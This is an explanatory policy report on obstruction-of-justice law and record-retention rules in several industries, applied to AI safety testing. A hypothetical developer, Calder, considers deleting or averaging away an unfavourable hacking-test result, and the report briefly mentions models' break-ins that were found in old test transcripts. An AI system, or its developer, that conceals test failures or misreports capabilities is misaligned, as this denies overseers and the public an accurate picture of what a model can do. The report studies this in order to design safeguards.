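Section 1519 covers destruction intended to obstruct a federal matter, "or in relation to or contemplation of any such matter". The last phrase is the hardest part of the section to interpret because, read literally, it might apply to a records manager who clears out old files while vaguely aware that an agency could one day ask for them.

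David Kernell, a student at the University of Tennessee, made this argument after a jury convicted him of obstruction. In September 2008 he got into the email account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice president, and posted its password on the message board 4chan, where another user claimed to have told the FBI. Kernell then cleared his browsing history, removed a web browser, deleted images from Palin's account and ran a program that overwrote many of the remnants. He did all this before the FBI contacted him, and probably began before he could be sure it was investigating. But he wrote on 4chan that he had deleted things because he feared an investigation.

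In *United States v. Kernell* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, conceded that Kernell had a point about the grammar of 18 U.S.C. § 1519 but upheld his conviction because it read the requirement of intent to obstruct into every part of the section. Under that reading, a person who shreds documents to obstruct an investigation he foresees is guilty even if it has not begun. The section does not cover routine destruction by someone who has decided in good faith that the documents have no bearing on a foreseeable federal matter.

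The prosecution still has to prove less than it did against Andersen. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the defendant need not know that a matter is pending or that it is federal, and the government need not prove a nexus to a particular proceeding. The last point is less settled than the others, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether its reasoning in *Andersen* applies to section 1519, and Kernell's lawyers pointed out that lower courts had disagreed about applying such limits. Leahy plainly did not want a nexus requirement, but the justices have twice since *Andersen* read Sarbanes-Oxley more narrowly than its wording suggests.

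### *Yates* and *Fischer*

In August 2007 an officer boarded a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico and found 72 red grouper shorter than the legal minimum of 20 inches. He told the captain, John Yates, to leave them in crates until the boat reached port. Yates had a crew member throw them into the sea and helped replace them with other fish. A jury convicted him of destroying a "tangible object" under section 1519, and he received 30 days in prison.

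The Supreme Court threw out that conviction by five votes to four in *Yates v. United States* (2015). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, held that the object must be "one used to record or preserve information", since Congress had Enron in mind. Justice Samuel Alito, the fifth vote, used a slightly different test, which Bracewell's *What A Fishy Case Tells Us*, a law firm's commentary, quotes as "something similar to records or documents".

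Neither definition helps an AI developer much. A test transcript is a record on any reading. A tested model's stored weights are less obviously a record, because no human can read them, but they sit on a device built to preserve information. Even Yates's lawyer accepted that such devices count. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, he told the justices that files in the cloud are tangible because "they are stored on a hard drive somewhere".

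*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Prosecutors charged Joseph Fischer under section 1512(c)(2), which follows the ban on destroying records and punishes anyone who "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. They argued that it covered every kind of obstruction, including violence. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed and limited the clause to conduct that impairs the availability or integrity of records, objects or other things used in the proceeding, such as testimony.

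The *Fischer* decision hardly affects someone who deletes files, because section 1512(c)(1) still covers that directly. The clause at issue in the case also still covers people who create false evidence, which might include a developer that invents a favourable test run for a congressional hearing. The phrase "official proceeding" is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that it includes proceedings before federal courts, grand juries, Congress and agencies, but that a number of courts require something more formal than a "mere investigation". Section 1519 has no such limit, so it is better suited to the early weeks of an inquiry, when records are most likely to disappear.

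Prosecutors do not often use the federal law against destroying records. They brought 12 prosecutions in the first six months of fiscal year 2025, through March, according to *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, a page from TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal enforcement.

### Tobacco and the routine policy

When an investigation was approaching, Andersen began enforcing a policy that nobody had followed. An Australian court had to decide whether a company could do something similar before anyone had sued it.

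Rolah McCabe, a smoker dying of lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian subsidiary in the state of Victoria in 2001. The company had destroyed thousands of documents under what it called its document retention policy. It destroyed many of them in 1998, soon after an earlier smoker's case ended and while it had no other such case to defend. In March 2002 Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had destroyed the documents to keep them from future plaintiffs, and that its lawyers had helped. He decided that McCabe could no longer have a fair trial and struck out the company's defence. That left the jury to decide only her damages, which it set at A$700,000.

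The state's Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in December 2002, two months after McCabe died. It rejected important parts of Eames's findings about the company's purpose. It also held that a court should impose this kind of penalty for destroying records before a lawsuit only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. A company that expected lawsuits but did not yet face one therefore had considerable freedom to destroy its records.

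Victoria's Crimes (Document Destruction) Act 2006 makes it a crime to destroy or conceal a document to prevent its use in a legal proceeding, if the person knows that the document is, or is reasonably likely to be, required as evidence. This applies even if the proceeding has not started. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company can also be guilty if its culture encouraged or tolerated the intention to destroy evidence, so prosecutors do not always have to identify a senior individual who was at fault.

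The Victorian offence is narrower than section 1519 in one way, because the person must know that the document is likely to be needed. But it covers private lawsuits, where section 1519 is harder to apply. If a manager at Calder had ordered the deletion of the transcripts of its chatbot's dangerous medical advice because "someone is going to get hurt and sue us", a Victorian prosecutor would have a plausible case. A US federal prosecutor would have to show that the manager also had a government matter in mind.

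A routine deletion policy can do as much damage if nobody suspends it. In October 1999, Judge Gladys Kessler ordered Philip Morris to preserve documents relevant to the US government's lawsuit against it and other cigarette makers. For at least two years afterward, the company kept deleting emails more than 60 days old every month. It discovered the problem in February 2002, let the deletions continue for two more months, and told the court in June. At least 11 of its senior officers and employees had also ignored an internal rule to print and keep important emails.

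In 2004 Kessler fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of the 11, and barred them from testifying at trial. The sanction was civil, and her findings of recklessness and gross indifference would not be enough for a conviction under section 1519. The fine was trivial for a company of that size, and nobody could say how much the emails would have helped the government.

### Volkswagen and the lawyer's warning

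A legal hold can backfire by showing employees which files are dangerous. At Volkswagen, word of the hold got out before the hold itself.

Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. By August 2015 US regulators were close to discovering this, and the company was preparing to admit it. According to the facts Volkswagen later accepted in its guilty plea, one of its in-house lawyers told engineers that a hold, an instruction to preserve documents, was about to arrive and that they should check what documents they had. Several of them took this as a suggestion to destroy the incriminating ones. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, some of which investigators later recovered.

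In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, conspiracy, and importing cars by means of false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The penalty covered the whole emissions fraud, so it doesn't show what the penalty for the deletions alone would have been. The obstruction charge was unusually easy to prove because many people took part, several cooperated with prosecutors, and the deletions came in a rush just before a legal hold that everyone knew was coming.

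In her emails at Andersen, Temple never told anyone to shred evidence, only to follow the retention policy, so a jury had to infer her intent from the timing. Lawyers have good reasons to remind staff about retention rules or tell them that a hold is coming. But the same reminder is much more suspicious when it goes only to the people with the most damaging files, or when the lawyer sends it after predicting an investigation and doesn't mention the exception for investigations.

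### The Theranos database

Sometimes a company hands over its records in a form nobody can read. Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its laboratory database held patients' results and quality-control data, the best available evidence of how often the tests were wrong. Prosecutors demanded the database in 2018. In late August the company, by then close to collapse, delivered a copy on an encrypted drive without a key needed to open it. Within days it had the original system dismantled as it closed the laboratory, and nobody managed to rebuild the system.

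Prosecutors blamed Theranos for the loss of the database. Lawyers for the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, argued that the government had been careless and that the data might have helped her. No one was charged over the loss. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts about patients. The database would have mattered most for the patient counts, but other weaknesses in those counts may explain the acquittals.

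An AI developer could effectively lose its evaluation records even if it kept every transcript. It might lose the decryption keys, or dismantle the only system that links each transcript to a model version. To convict anyone under section 1519, a prosecutor would have to show that this was deliberate and didn't result from confusion while the company was moving offices or running out of money.

### Meta and research that leaves no record

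In September 2025 current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on how children used its virtual-reality products. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager told researchers that adults in virtual reality had made sexual advances to his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a superior then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

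The employees also alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked sensitive studies, and that the screening became stricter after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. The legal advice included conducting the most sensitive research under attorney–client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

Meta rejected the accusations as a false narrative built from a few selected documents. It pointed out that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also argued that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This privacy argument is serious, because anyone who deleted the German recording for that reason did not intend to obstruct anything.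 But it explains less well why the researchers could not have kept an anonymous note of what the boy reported.

The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on related evidence in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. She held that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or block findings to reduce the company's liability. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Meta replied that the discussions were routine and that it had deleted no research findings. The ruling decided what Meta had to hand over, not whether anyone had destroyed evidence.

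The allegations also show that the obstruction offences can do little about records that nobody makes. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to drop a question from a study, or managers discuss a bad result by telephone, there is no record to destroy. Chat messages that erase themselves, as Google's did, are a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that someone who switches to disappearing messages to thwart an investigation has chosen to destroy each one. The defence would answer that the company never promised to keep casual conversations, and it would have a fair chance of persuading a jury unless someone had written down the reason for the switch.

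### A deleted AI evaluation under section 1519

Suppose the transcripts of Calder 3's March hacking test disappear in June. The public has seen the 31% result from May but not the 54% result from March. Newspapers have just reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is demanding safety documents from other AI developers, but Calder has heard nothing from the agency.

The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists the elements a prosecutor must prove. The defendant must have knowingly destroyed, altered, concealed or falsified a record, and must have intended to obstruct or influence an actual or contemplated investigation of a federal matter.

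An empty folder may not be enough to prove that Calder destroyed the transcripts. In an earlier case from the same circuit, a defendant named Katakis meant to delete emails, but the government could not prove that he succeeded, and moving them to a "deleted items" folder was not enough. If Calder's engineer dragged the March folder to the trash and forgot to empty it, the charge would probably fail. Section 1512(c)(1) covers attempts, but it requires an official proceeding, which an early FTC inquiry may not be.

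The federal connection is easier to show. The FTC is a federal agency, and misleading the public about a product's safety falls within its consumer protection work. The engineer would not need to know that. If she wanted to thwart a state inquiry into something the FTC could also investigate, a prosecutor could still try to charge her under section 1519. But if her only worry was a journalist, a competitor or an injured user's lawyer, she had no government investigation in mind and the section would not apply.

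Most of the trial would be about her intent. If an automatic schedule deleted every transcript after 90 days, and nobody at Calder considered the March run, there would be no crime, even if the public lost the best evidence of what the model could do. But if the head of testing had written to her, "The FTC will get to us next, so lose the March run," and she deleted it for that reason, both of them could face charges, and so could the company. It would be no defence that the FTC had not yet written to Calder.

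The more likely case resembles Andersen's. A week after the news about the FTC, a Calder lawyer reminds the testing team that transcripts are due for deletion after 90 days, and the team deletes them. The lawyer can cite the Supreme Court's remark about valid retention policies. The prosecutor would ask whether the team had ever followed the 90-day rule before, whether the policy made an exception for investigations, and whether the team deleted the May transcripts at the same time. If the team kept the flattering run and deleted the embarrassing one, the policy would be a weak explanation. A false statement to the FTC afterwards, for example that Calder had tested the model only once, would weaken Calder's defense further.

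Calder might reply that it had other reasons, such as the cost of storage or the danger of keeping working hacking methods on its servers. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, it is enough that obstruction was a substantial reason, even if it was not the main one. Evidence from before the news broke would help the defence most. A security review from April that recommended deleting the transcripts would be hard for a prosecutor to explain away. So would an email asking the lawyer whether the deletion was allowed, provided that the sender also told him about the FTC and the 54%.

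Calder could also argue that the 20 disputed successes made the March run worthless. Section 1519 does not require the destroyed record to be accurate or damaging, so the engineer would be guilty if she deleted the transcripts to keep them from the FTC, even if the transcripts would have cleared the company. But if she thought a faulty test was not worth keeping, and had no investigation in mind, she committed no crime. The FTC would then have to work from the sentence that gives the 31% figure.

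## How do other industries make companies keep unfavourable records?

Drug makers, stockbrokers, auditors, airlines and chemical companies must all keep certain records even when nobody is suing or investigating them. These rules are much easier to enforce than the obstruction laws. A prosecutor who charges an engineer over a deleted AI evaluation has to prove why she deleted it, but an inspector at a drug factory only has to show that a required test result is missing.

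### Medicines: keeping the failed tests

Before a company sells a batch of tablets, it tests samples against a specification, such as containing between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose. *General requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests necessary" to show that the batch complies. The company must keep the instrument graphs, the calculations, the result and the signature or initials of the person who ran the test, and a second person must sign to confirm that they checked the originals. The company must keep these records for at least a year after the batch expires, and inspectors can ask for them at any time.

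When a drug batch fails a test, the company must investigate the failure and write a report, even if the batch has already shipped. It must also check whether the same fault affects other batches. A failed test therefore produces more records than a successful one, and deleting the result would not hide the failure if the investigation report survived.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same principle to computer files. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), FDA's guidance on good manufacturing practice, says the retained records must include "obvious errors and failing, passing, and suspect data". If a company has a sound reason to disregard a result, it still sends the original to the quality department, with a report justifying the decision. Staff may not write a reading on scrap paper, copy it out and throw the paper away. If they abort a run, the system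 should log that, and they should explain why they stopped.

The main technical safeguard is the audit trail, an automatic record of who created, changed or deleted an entry, and when. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, part of the rules known as Part 11, says a change must not obscure what was there before, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. An audit trail doesn't stop anyone from deleting a file, so somebody has to read it. The 2018 guidance says the people who review a record should also review its audit trail. It also says system administrators, who can alter files and settings, should be independent of the staff responsible for the contents.

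The FDA acknowledged drug companies' concerns that some readings of Part 11, including its rules on audit trails and retention, would make compliance much more expensive and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health.

### Barr Laboratories and retesting until a batch passes

Keeping every result matters most when a company can repeat a test. Suppose a bad batch has a one-in-ten chance of passing any single test. Over seven independent tests, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once. A company that keeps only the pass can then sell the batch with no record of the failures. This practice is known as "testing into compliance", and BioPharm International, a trade journal, describes it as the most significant abuse of statistics in drug testing.

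The leading case is *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, brought against a maker of generic drugs. In 1989 FDA inspectors criticised Barr for not investigating failed tests and not explaining its retests, and they found many of the same problems in 1991 and 1992. The government then asked the US District Court for the District of New Jersey to halt or recall many of Barr's products, and the court ruled in February 1993.

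By then Barr had a procedure for failed chemical tests. If a review of the laboratory work found no mistake, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both got passing results and the average of all three results also passed, Barr released the batch. With a minimum of 90%, results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass. Judge Alfred Wolin rejected this two-out-of-three rule, even though other companies used it.

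He required a company to investigate a failed test before retesting. If the company finds that the analyst made a mistake, a retest can replace the original result. If it finds nothing, it must run enough retests to outweigh the failure. The number depends on the drug's history and the type of test. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six would not be enough but seven out of eight might be. The company must also stop testing at a point it set in advance, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory.

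Wolin gave the government only part of what it wanted. He refused to treat every failing result as a failed batch, and he complained that the regulations were so vague that both sides could defend their reading of them. He also declined to shut Barr down, because it had improved a great deal since the inspections, but he ordered it to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that it could make each one reliably. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, a trade press story, describes a later consent order that required Barr, whenever it brought back a suspended product, to report every failing result to FDA for two years.

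The FDA soon wrote parts of the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspectors, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. But BioPharm International argues that "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response to them turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) is the current version of the policy. Under it, a company should set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not change it because of the results. If nobody can find an error in the first test, both the failing and the passing results go into the report. A failing result doesn't always mean rejecting the batch. In one of FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% falls just below the limit, seven retests all come out at about 99%, and a thorough investigation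 finds nothing wrong. The company might reasonably release the drug, with all eight results on file.

A drug company can discard a test result only if it documents an event that reasonably explains it. Under that rule, Calder could probably discard only eight of the 20 disputed successes in its March hacking test, the ones that both reviewers rejected. That would lower the model's success rate from 54% to exactly the 50% threshold.

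The 31% from May would not replace the March result either. A retest uses the same sample, but Calder had repaired the tasks and retrained the model before the May run. That run is more like a test of a reprocessed batch, which a drug company may sell if it meets the specification. Calder could release the later version based on the May run, but it would have to keep the March result. It could not average the two to get a comfortable 42.5%, because FDA warns against using an average to hide a failing result among passing ones.

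The *Barr* case also exposed a gap in the drug rules. Barr had destroyed the minutes of its management's quality reviews, and the government cited this as poor record-keeping. Wolin called the practice "not admirable" but found that the regulations did not forbid it, because Barr described the minutes as internal self-evaluation and nobody had proved otherwise. An AI law that copied the drug rules word for word might require Calder to keep its transcripts but let it delete the messages in which the head of testing warned the product team.

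### What inspectors found at Intas

In November 2022 FDA inspectors visited a factory in Gujarat, India, where Intas Pharmaceuticals made drugs for the US market. They found a truck about 150 metres from the factory, full of plastic bags of shredded and hand-torn documents. According to their report (FDA, 2022), they pieced some of the scraps together with help from Intas employees. The scraps included weight slips from the laboratory's scales, which showed that a senior employee had weighed out samples of the same batches several times. The inspectors called this an attempt to hide discrepancies in the tests. They also described the quality department's lack of oversight as a "cascade of failure".

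FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), a warning letter to the company's chief executive, reports that an analyst poured acetic acid into a bin containing weight slips. A colleague told managers on 22 November, but Intas did not start investigating for six days. The laboratory had also aborted hundreds of test sequences in less than three years, and although it investigated each one, it had no adequate system for spotting patterns.

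Intas had a data-integrity policy, but some of its equipment made the policy easy to evade. One instrument could save results electronically, but the laboratory relied on paper printouts, which staff could throw away. Another had no audit trail, so reviewers could not tell if someone had left out a result. However, the machine numbered every sample in sequence on one type of printout, so when inspectors tried to match the numbers to the files, they could see which printouts Intas could not produce.

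US law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, even if the tablets are fine, so FDA did not have to prove that any Intas drug was dangerous. On 1 June 2023 it put the factory on an import alert, which lets it stop the factory's products at the border and is a much more serious threat to a manufacturer than a modest fine.

It did not make Intas fully compliant, however. FDA had already cited similar problems at the same factory in 2019. In May 2023 inspectors visited a second Intas plant. Workers there had revised particle counts so that failing batches could be exported, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds Poor Data Integrity At Second Intas Plant*. In another warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), FDA accuses the company of not properly investigating discrepancies and failures.

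The penalty also harmed patients. The first factory had made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, and hospitals ran short when Intas stopped production there after the inspection. FDA later exempted some Intas drugs from the import alert because patients needed them. Regulators may hesitate to ban a product once many people depend on it.

### Finance: storage that nobody can overwrite

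The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to keep their main trading and accounting records for six years and their business communications for three. It covers messages about the firm's business even when they are embarrassing, so employees don't have to judge an email's content before saving it.

From 1997 the rule required brokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). At first this meant optical discs. Later, brokers could instead use software that blocked deletion of a file until its retention period ended. WORM storage protects records even from a dishonest executive, but it is awkward to use. Many brokers kept one system for daily work and a second, locked copy that only a regulator was likely to want. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), brokers had long seen little benefit in the locked copies.

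Sidley's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) explains that in October 2022 the SEC decided to let brokers use an audit trail instead of write-once storage. According to National Law Review, the system must be able to recreate the original record if someone modifies or deletes it, which is stricter than only requiring it to note that a deletion took place. But whether an audit trail can be trusted depends on the people who can switch it off, which is one reason some engineers prefer cryptographic logs.

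The SEC also limited the audit trail to the records a broker must keep, so it does not cover every draft, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). For example, a broker must keep a daily record of all purchases and sales, but not a separate history of each update during the day. An AI rule would need a similar line between the transcript of a test run and the temporary files the software produces along the way.

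The rule also requires a named person or company to be able to retrieve a broker's records and to promise to give them to regulators if asked. Before the 2022 changes, this had to be an outside company, but it can now be a senior executive of the broker. Theranos, which handed over its database without the key, had no such arrangement.

### Fines for messages that nobody saved

Secure storage doesn't preserve messages that employees send outside it. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that its staff had for years discussed business on WhatsApp, by text and in personal email accounts, which the firm did not archive. Managers responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages did the same. As a result, the firm could not search those messages when the SEC sent it subpoenas. It paid the SEC $125 million.

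Many similar cases followed. *SEC's Off-Channel Communication Enforcement Continues*, a summary by the compliance company IQ-EQ, lists $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 Wall Street firms in September 2022 alone and notes that many of the cases involved no other substantive violation. The SEC did not have to show what the lost messages said or that anyone had meant to hide them. In the Google litigation, by contrast, judges spent years examining why chats had disappeared.

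By the end of September 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, according to an SEC statement quoted in BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. Another 12 firms agreed to pay more than $63 million in January 2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has also fined firms more than $1 billion.

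The largest firms can afford these totals. The $125 million was slightly less than JPMorgan earned in an average day in 2021. For smaller firms, the incentive to report themselves may matter more. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* reports penalties from $400,000 to $50 million in August 2024, with large reductions for three firms that had reported themselves. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), one investment adviser paid nothing a few weeks later because it had reported itself, fixed the problem and helped the SEC investigate someone else.

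It is unclear how long the campaign will last. In *SEC Fines Surge on Biden Enforcements Now Shifting Under Trump* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected the SEC's fines to fall as its priorities changed. If they do, firms will still have the same duty to keep messages, but the penalty for ignoring it will depend on who runs the agency.

### The seven-year rule for audit papers

An SEC rule adopted after the Enron scandal requires auditors to keep, for seven years after an audit ends, any records connected with it that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data.

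The SEC's rule for auditors deals with unfavourable evidence more directly than any other rule in these industries. Auditors must keep a document whether it supports their final conclusion or contains information on a significant matter that is "inconsistent with" that conclusion. The SEC first proposed "cast doubt on", but chose the narrower "inconsistent with" after auditors objected. The rule also specifically covers records of differences in professional judgment and how the auditors resolved them. Auditors can usually discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, unless they contain such inconsistent information.

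This would require Calder to keep both reviewers' notes on the 20 disputed successes, and probably the head of testing's warning, but not every unfinished draft of the release memo.

Audit standards also set a deadline for completing the file. Auditors of US public companies now have 14 days after issuing a report to assemble their papers, down from 45. After that they may not remove anything, and they must date, sign and explain anything they add. Even so, Deloitte's Brazilian firm paid $8 million in 2016 after its staff altered working papers to mislead inspectors and then lied to investigators.

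### Aviation: freezing the evidence after an accident

Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data such as speed and altitude and one for cockpit sound. Both record in a loop, replacing the oldest material with new. The law has required most US airliners to keep at least 25 hours of flight data but only two hours of sound.

Evidence gets stronger protection after an aircraft accident or one of a list of serious incidents. A federal regulation, 49 CFR 830.10, requires the aircraft operator to preserve the wreckage, the recordings, and the maintenance and crew records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, takes custody of them or releases them. The operator must also keep all internal documents and memoranda about the event until the NTSB says otherwise. This duty resembles a legal hold, but it begins automatically, so nobody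 has to decide whether a lawsuit is likely.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely with all 177 people aboard. Nobody cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder in time, so it kept running on the ground and recorded over the accident. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said a maintenance crew went to get the recorder at around the two-hour mark. She added that cockpit recordings had also been overwritten in ten NTSB investigations since 2018.

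The loss deprived investigators of the crew's conversation during the emergency, but they still found the cause. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets and had closed it without the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of that work, but the company could not find one, and security video from the factory had been overwritten. The most useful surviving evidence was a photo attached to an employee's text message, which showed the panel closed with bolts missing.

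Congress responded in May 2024 by requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on passenger airliners within six years. The NTSB had recommended the change in 2018, and Europe already required such recorders on new large aircraft. The new recorders give an airline a day instead of two hours to secure a recording before it is overwritten, but they would not have helped with the missing factory record.

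The statute's civil penalty for breaking the preservation rule is only $1,000, adjusted for inflation, although a person who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years. Airlines have stronger reasons to cooperate, because they need an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration and must keep working with its inspectors.

### Chemicals: complaints and substantial risks

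A chemical company must keep records of complaints even if it thinks they are wrong. Section 8(c) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires it to record allegations that one of its substances has caused a significant adverse reaction in people or the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines an allegation as a statement "made without formal proof or regard for evidence". If a worker says a solvent damaged her lungs, the company must keep her complaint and the results of any investigation, even if its doctors are sure she is mistaken.

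Companies must keep allegations about employees' health for 30 years and other allegations for five. The longer period makes sense because some diseases take decades to appear, and a pattern may emerge only after many workers have complained. To keep the files manageable, EPA requires companies to record only reactions that suggest serious impairment or lasting damage, and it exempts effects already known to occur in humans. Companies have to send EPA the records only if it asks for them.

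Section 8(e) goes further by requiring a company to tell EPA immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk. EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. Companies have often disagreed with EPA about which findings meet that test, and EPA once had to offer an amnesty to get them to hand over old studies.

DuPont's handling of PFOA shows why companies may need a duty to report findings as well as keep records. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that the chemical had passed from at least one mother to her baby. It did not tell EPA, and it did not promptly report the PFOA it found in local drinking water.

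EPA received the 1981 data twenty years later from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people who lived near the plant, who had obtained the company's documents through litigation. EPA brought a case in 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $16.5 million total was EPA's largest administrative settlement of that kind at the time, but less than 1% of DuPont's profit that year.

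Bilott might never have proved what DuPont knew if the company had not kept the evidence. But for two decades only DuPont could see the files, so they did not protect the plant's workers or neighbours.

### The four regimes compared

| | Medicines | Finance and auditing | Aviation | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies keep | All data from required tests, including failures | Brokers' trading records and business messages; audit papers, including inconsistent evidence | Flight and cockpit recordings; after an accident, wreckage and related documents | Allegations of serious harm |
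| For how long | At least one year after the batch expires | Six years for main trading records, three for messages, seven for audit papers | 25 hours of flight data and two of sound, rising to 25; after an accident, until the NTSB allows disposal | 30 years for employees' health, five for other allegations |
| How alteration comes to light | Audit trails, second reviewers, inspections | Locked storage or audit trails; audit files that close on a set date | Protected recorders; NTSB custody | Mainly EPA inspections and lawsuits, with no special storage rule |
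| Cost of a breach | Import bans, halted products, court orders | Fines without proof of intent; prison for wilful destruction of audit papers | Small civil penalties; prison for hiding wreckage | Civil penalties of up to about $50,000 per violation per day |
| A failure | Torn and shredded test records at Intas | Unsaved messages at JPMorgan and more than 100 other firms | Cockpit sound lost after the Alaska Airlines accident | DuPont's unreported PFOA findings |

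### What would work for AI testing

The drug industry's duty to keep complete data would be the easiest of these rules to apply to AI developers. Their testing software already writes a transcript of each run, so developers would mainly have to stop deleting the transcripts. They could also number every run in sequence, as the machine at Intas did, and log the runs they abort. The auditors' rule would fill the gap that the *Barr* case exposed, because it covers disagreements and contrary evidence as well as test data.

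A strict limit on retesting would be a mistake, though. A drug company has a reason to repeat a test when the result is bad, but outsiders should often want an AI developer to repeat a hacking test when the result is good, because a low score may only reflect weak testing. If Calder could run the test only twice, it might not find out what the model can do. It would be better to allow any number of runs, keep records of them all, and require a documented reason before a lower score can replace a higher one.

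The chemical industry's rule on allegations would suit reports from users and outside researchers. A developer would have to file a report even if it did not agree that its model had caused harm. The rule would need a threshold for seriousness, however, because a popular chatbot attracts far more complaints than a solvent does, and most of them are about trivial mistakes.

Other parts of these regimes would be harder to copy. Drug companies test against specifications that are often public and that FDA can enforce. Calder chose its own hacking tasks and 50% threshold, so an inspector would have trouble deciding which tests were "necessary" and whether one was missing. Calder could partly solve this by filing its test plan with a regulator before the first run. The plan would then serve as the specification, although a company could still write an easy one. The argument in the *Barr* case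 over what counted as a failure suggests that even established standards can be disputed.

Penalties that depend on official permission would also be difficult to transfer. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because its records are bad, and brokers and airlines need permission to operate. A developer in the United States does not need a licence to release a model, so a regulator there could not threaten to revoke one. Fines like those for unsaved messages would be easier to introduce because they require neither a licence nor proof of intent, but they would have to be large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

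Inspectors caught Intas partly because they were on the premises and could find torn papers in a truck. Deleting a folder from a cloud server leaves no such physical evidence, so an AI regulator would depend much more on evidence that the developer can't alter, such as locked storage or a copy held by an outside company, as the old rule for brokers required.

Aviation's approach is probably the least suitable for AI, because its strongest duties begin with an accident and so depend on people noticing it. Everyone on the Alaska Airlines flight knew that part of the wall had gone. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts, and by then the earliest break-in was about three months old. Under a 90-day deletion schedule, its transcript might already have been gone.

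## What do AI laws require developers to keep?

As of December 2026, none of the main US laws on frontier AI plainly requires a developer to keep an unfavourable safety result that it never published. New York enacted such a requirement in 2025 but replaced it before any company had to comply. The European Union goes further by requiring developers to document how they evaluated their models and what they found, and it can fine them for negligent as well as deliberate breaches.

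Most of these laws are about disclosure. When they require storage, the requirement usually covers a document that the developer publishes or an auditor writes, not raw test files.

### SB 1047 and the duty to keep tests

The idea of a legal duty to keep AI test records became prominent with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. Before releasing one of the largest models, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record the "specific tests and test results" used in that assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and keep that information for as long as the model was available, plus five years. According to the legislature's digest of the bill, the developer would have had to keep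 the unredacted report of a yearly independent audit for the same period.

This was a real retention duty because it applied whether or not the developer published anything. But Calder could have argued that its final assessment used only the May hacking test (score 31%), not the March test (54%). California's attorney general would probably have answered that Calder repaired the tasks and retrained the model because of what happened in March, so the March results were part of the assessment too.

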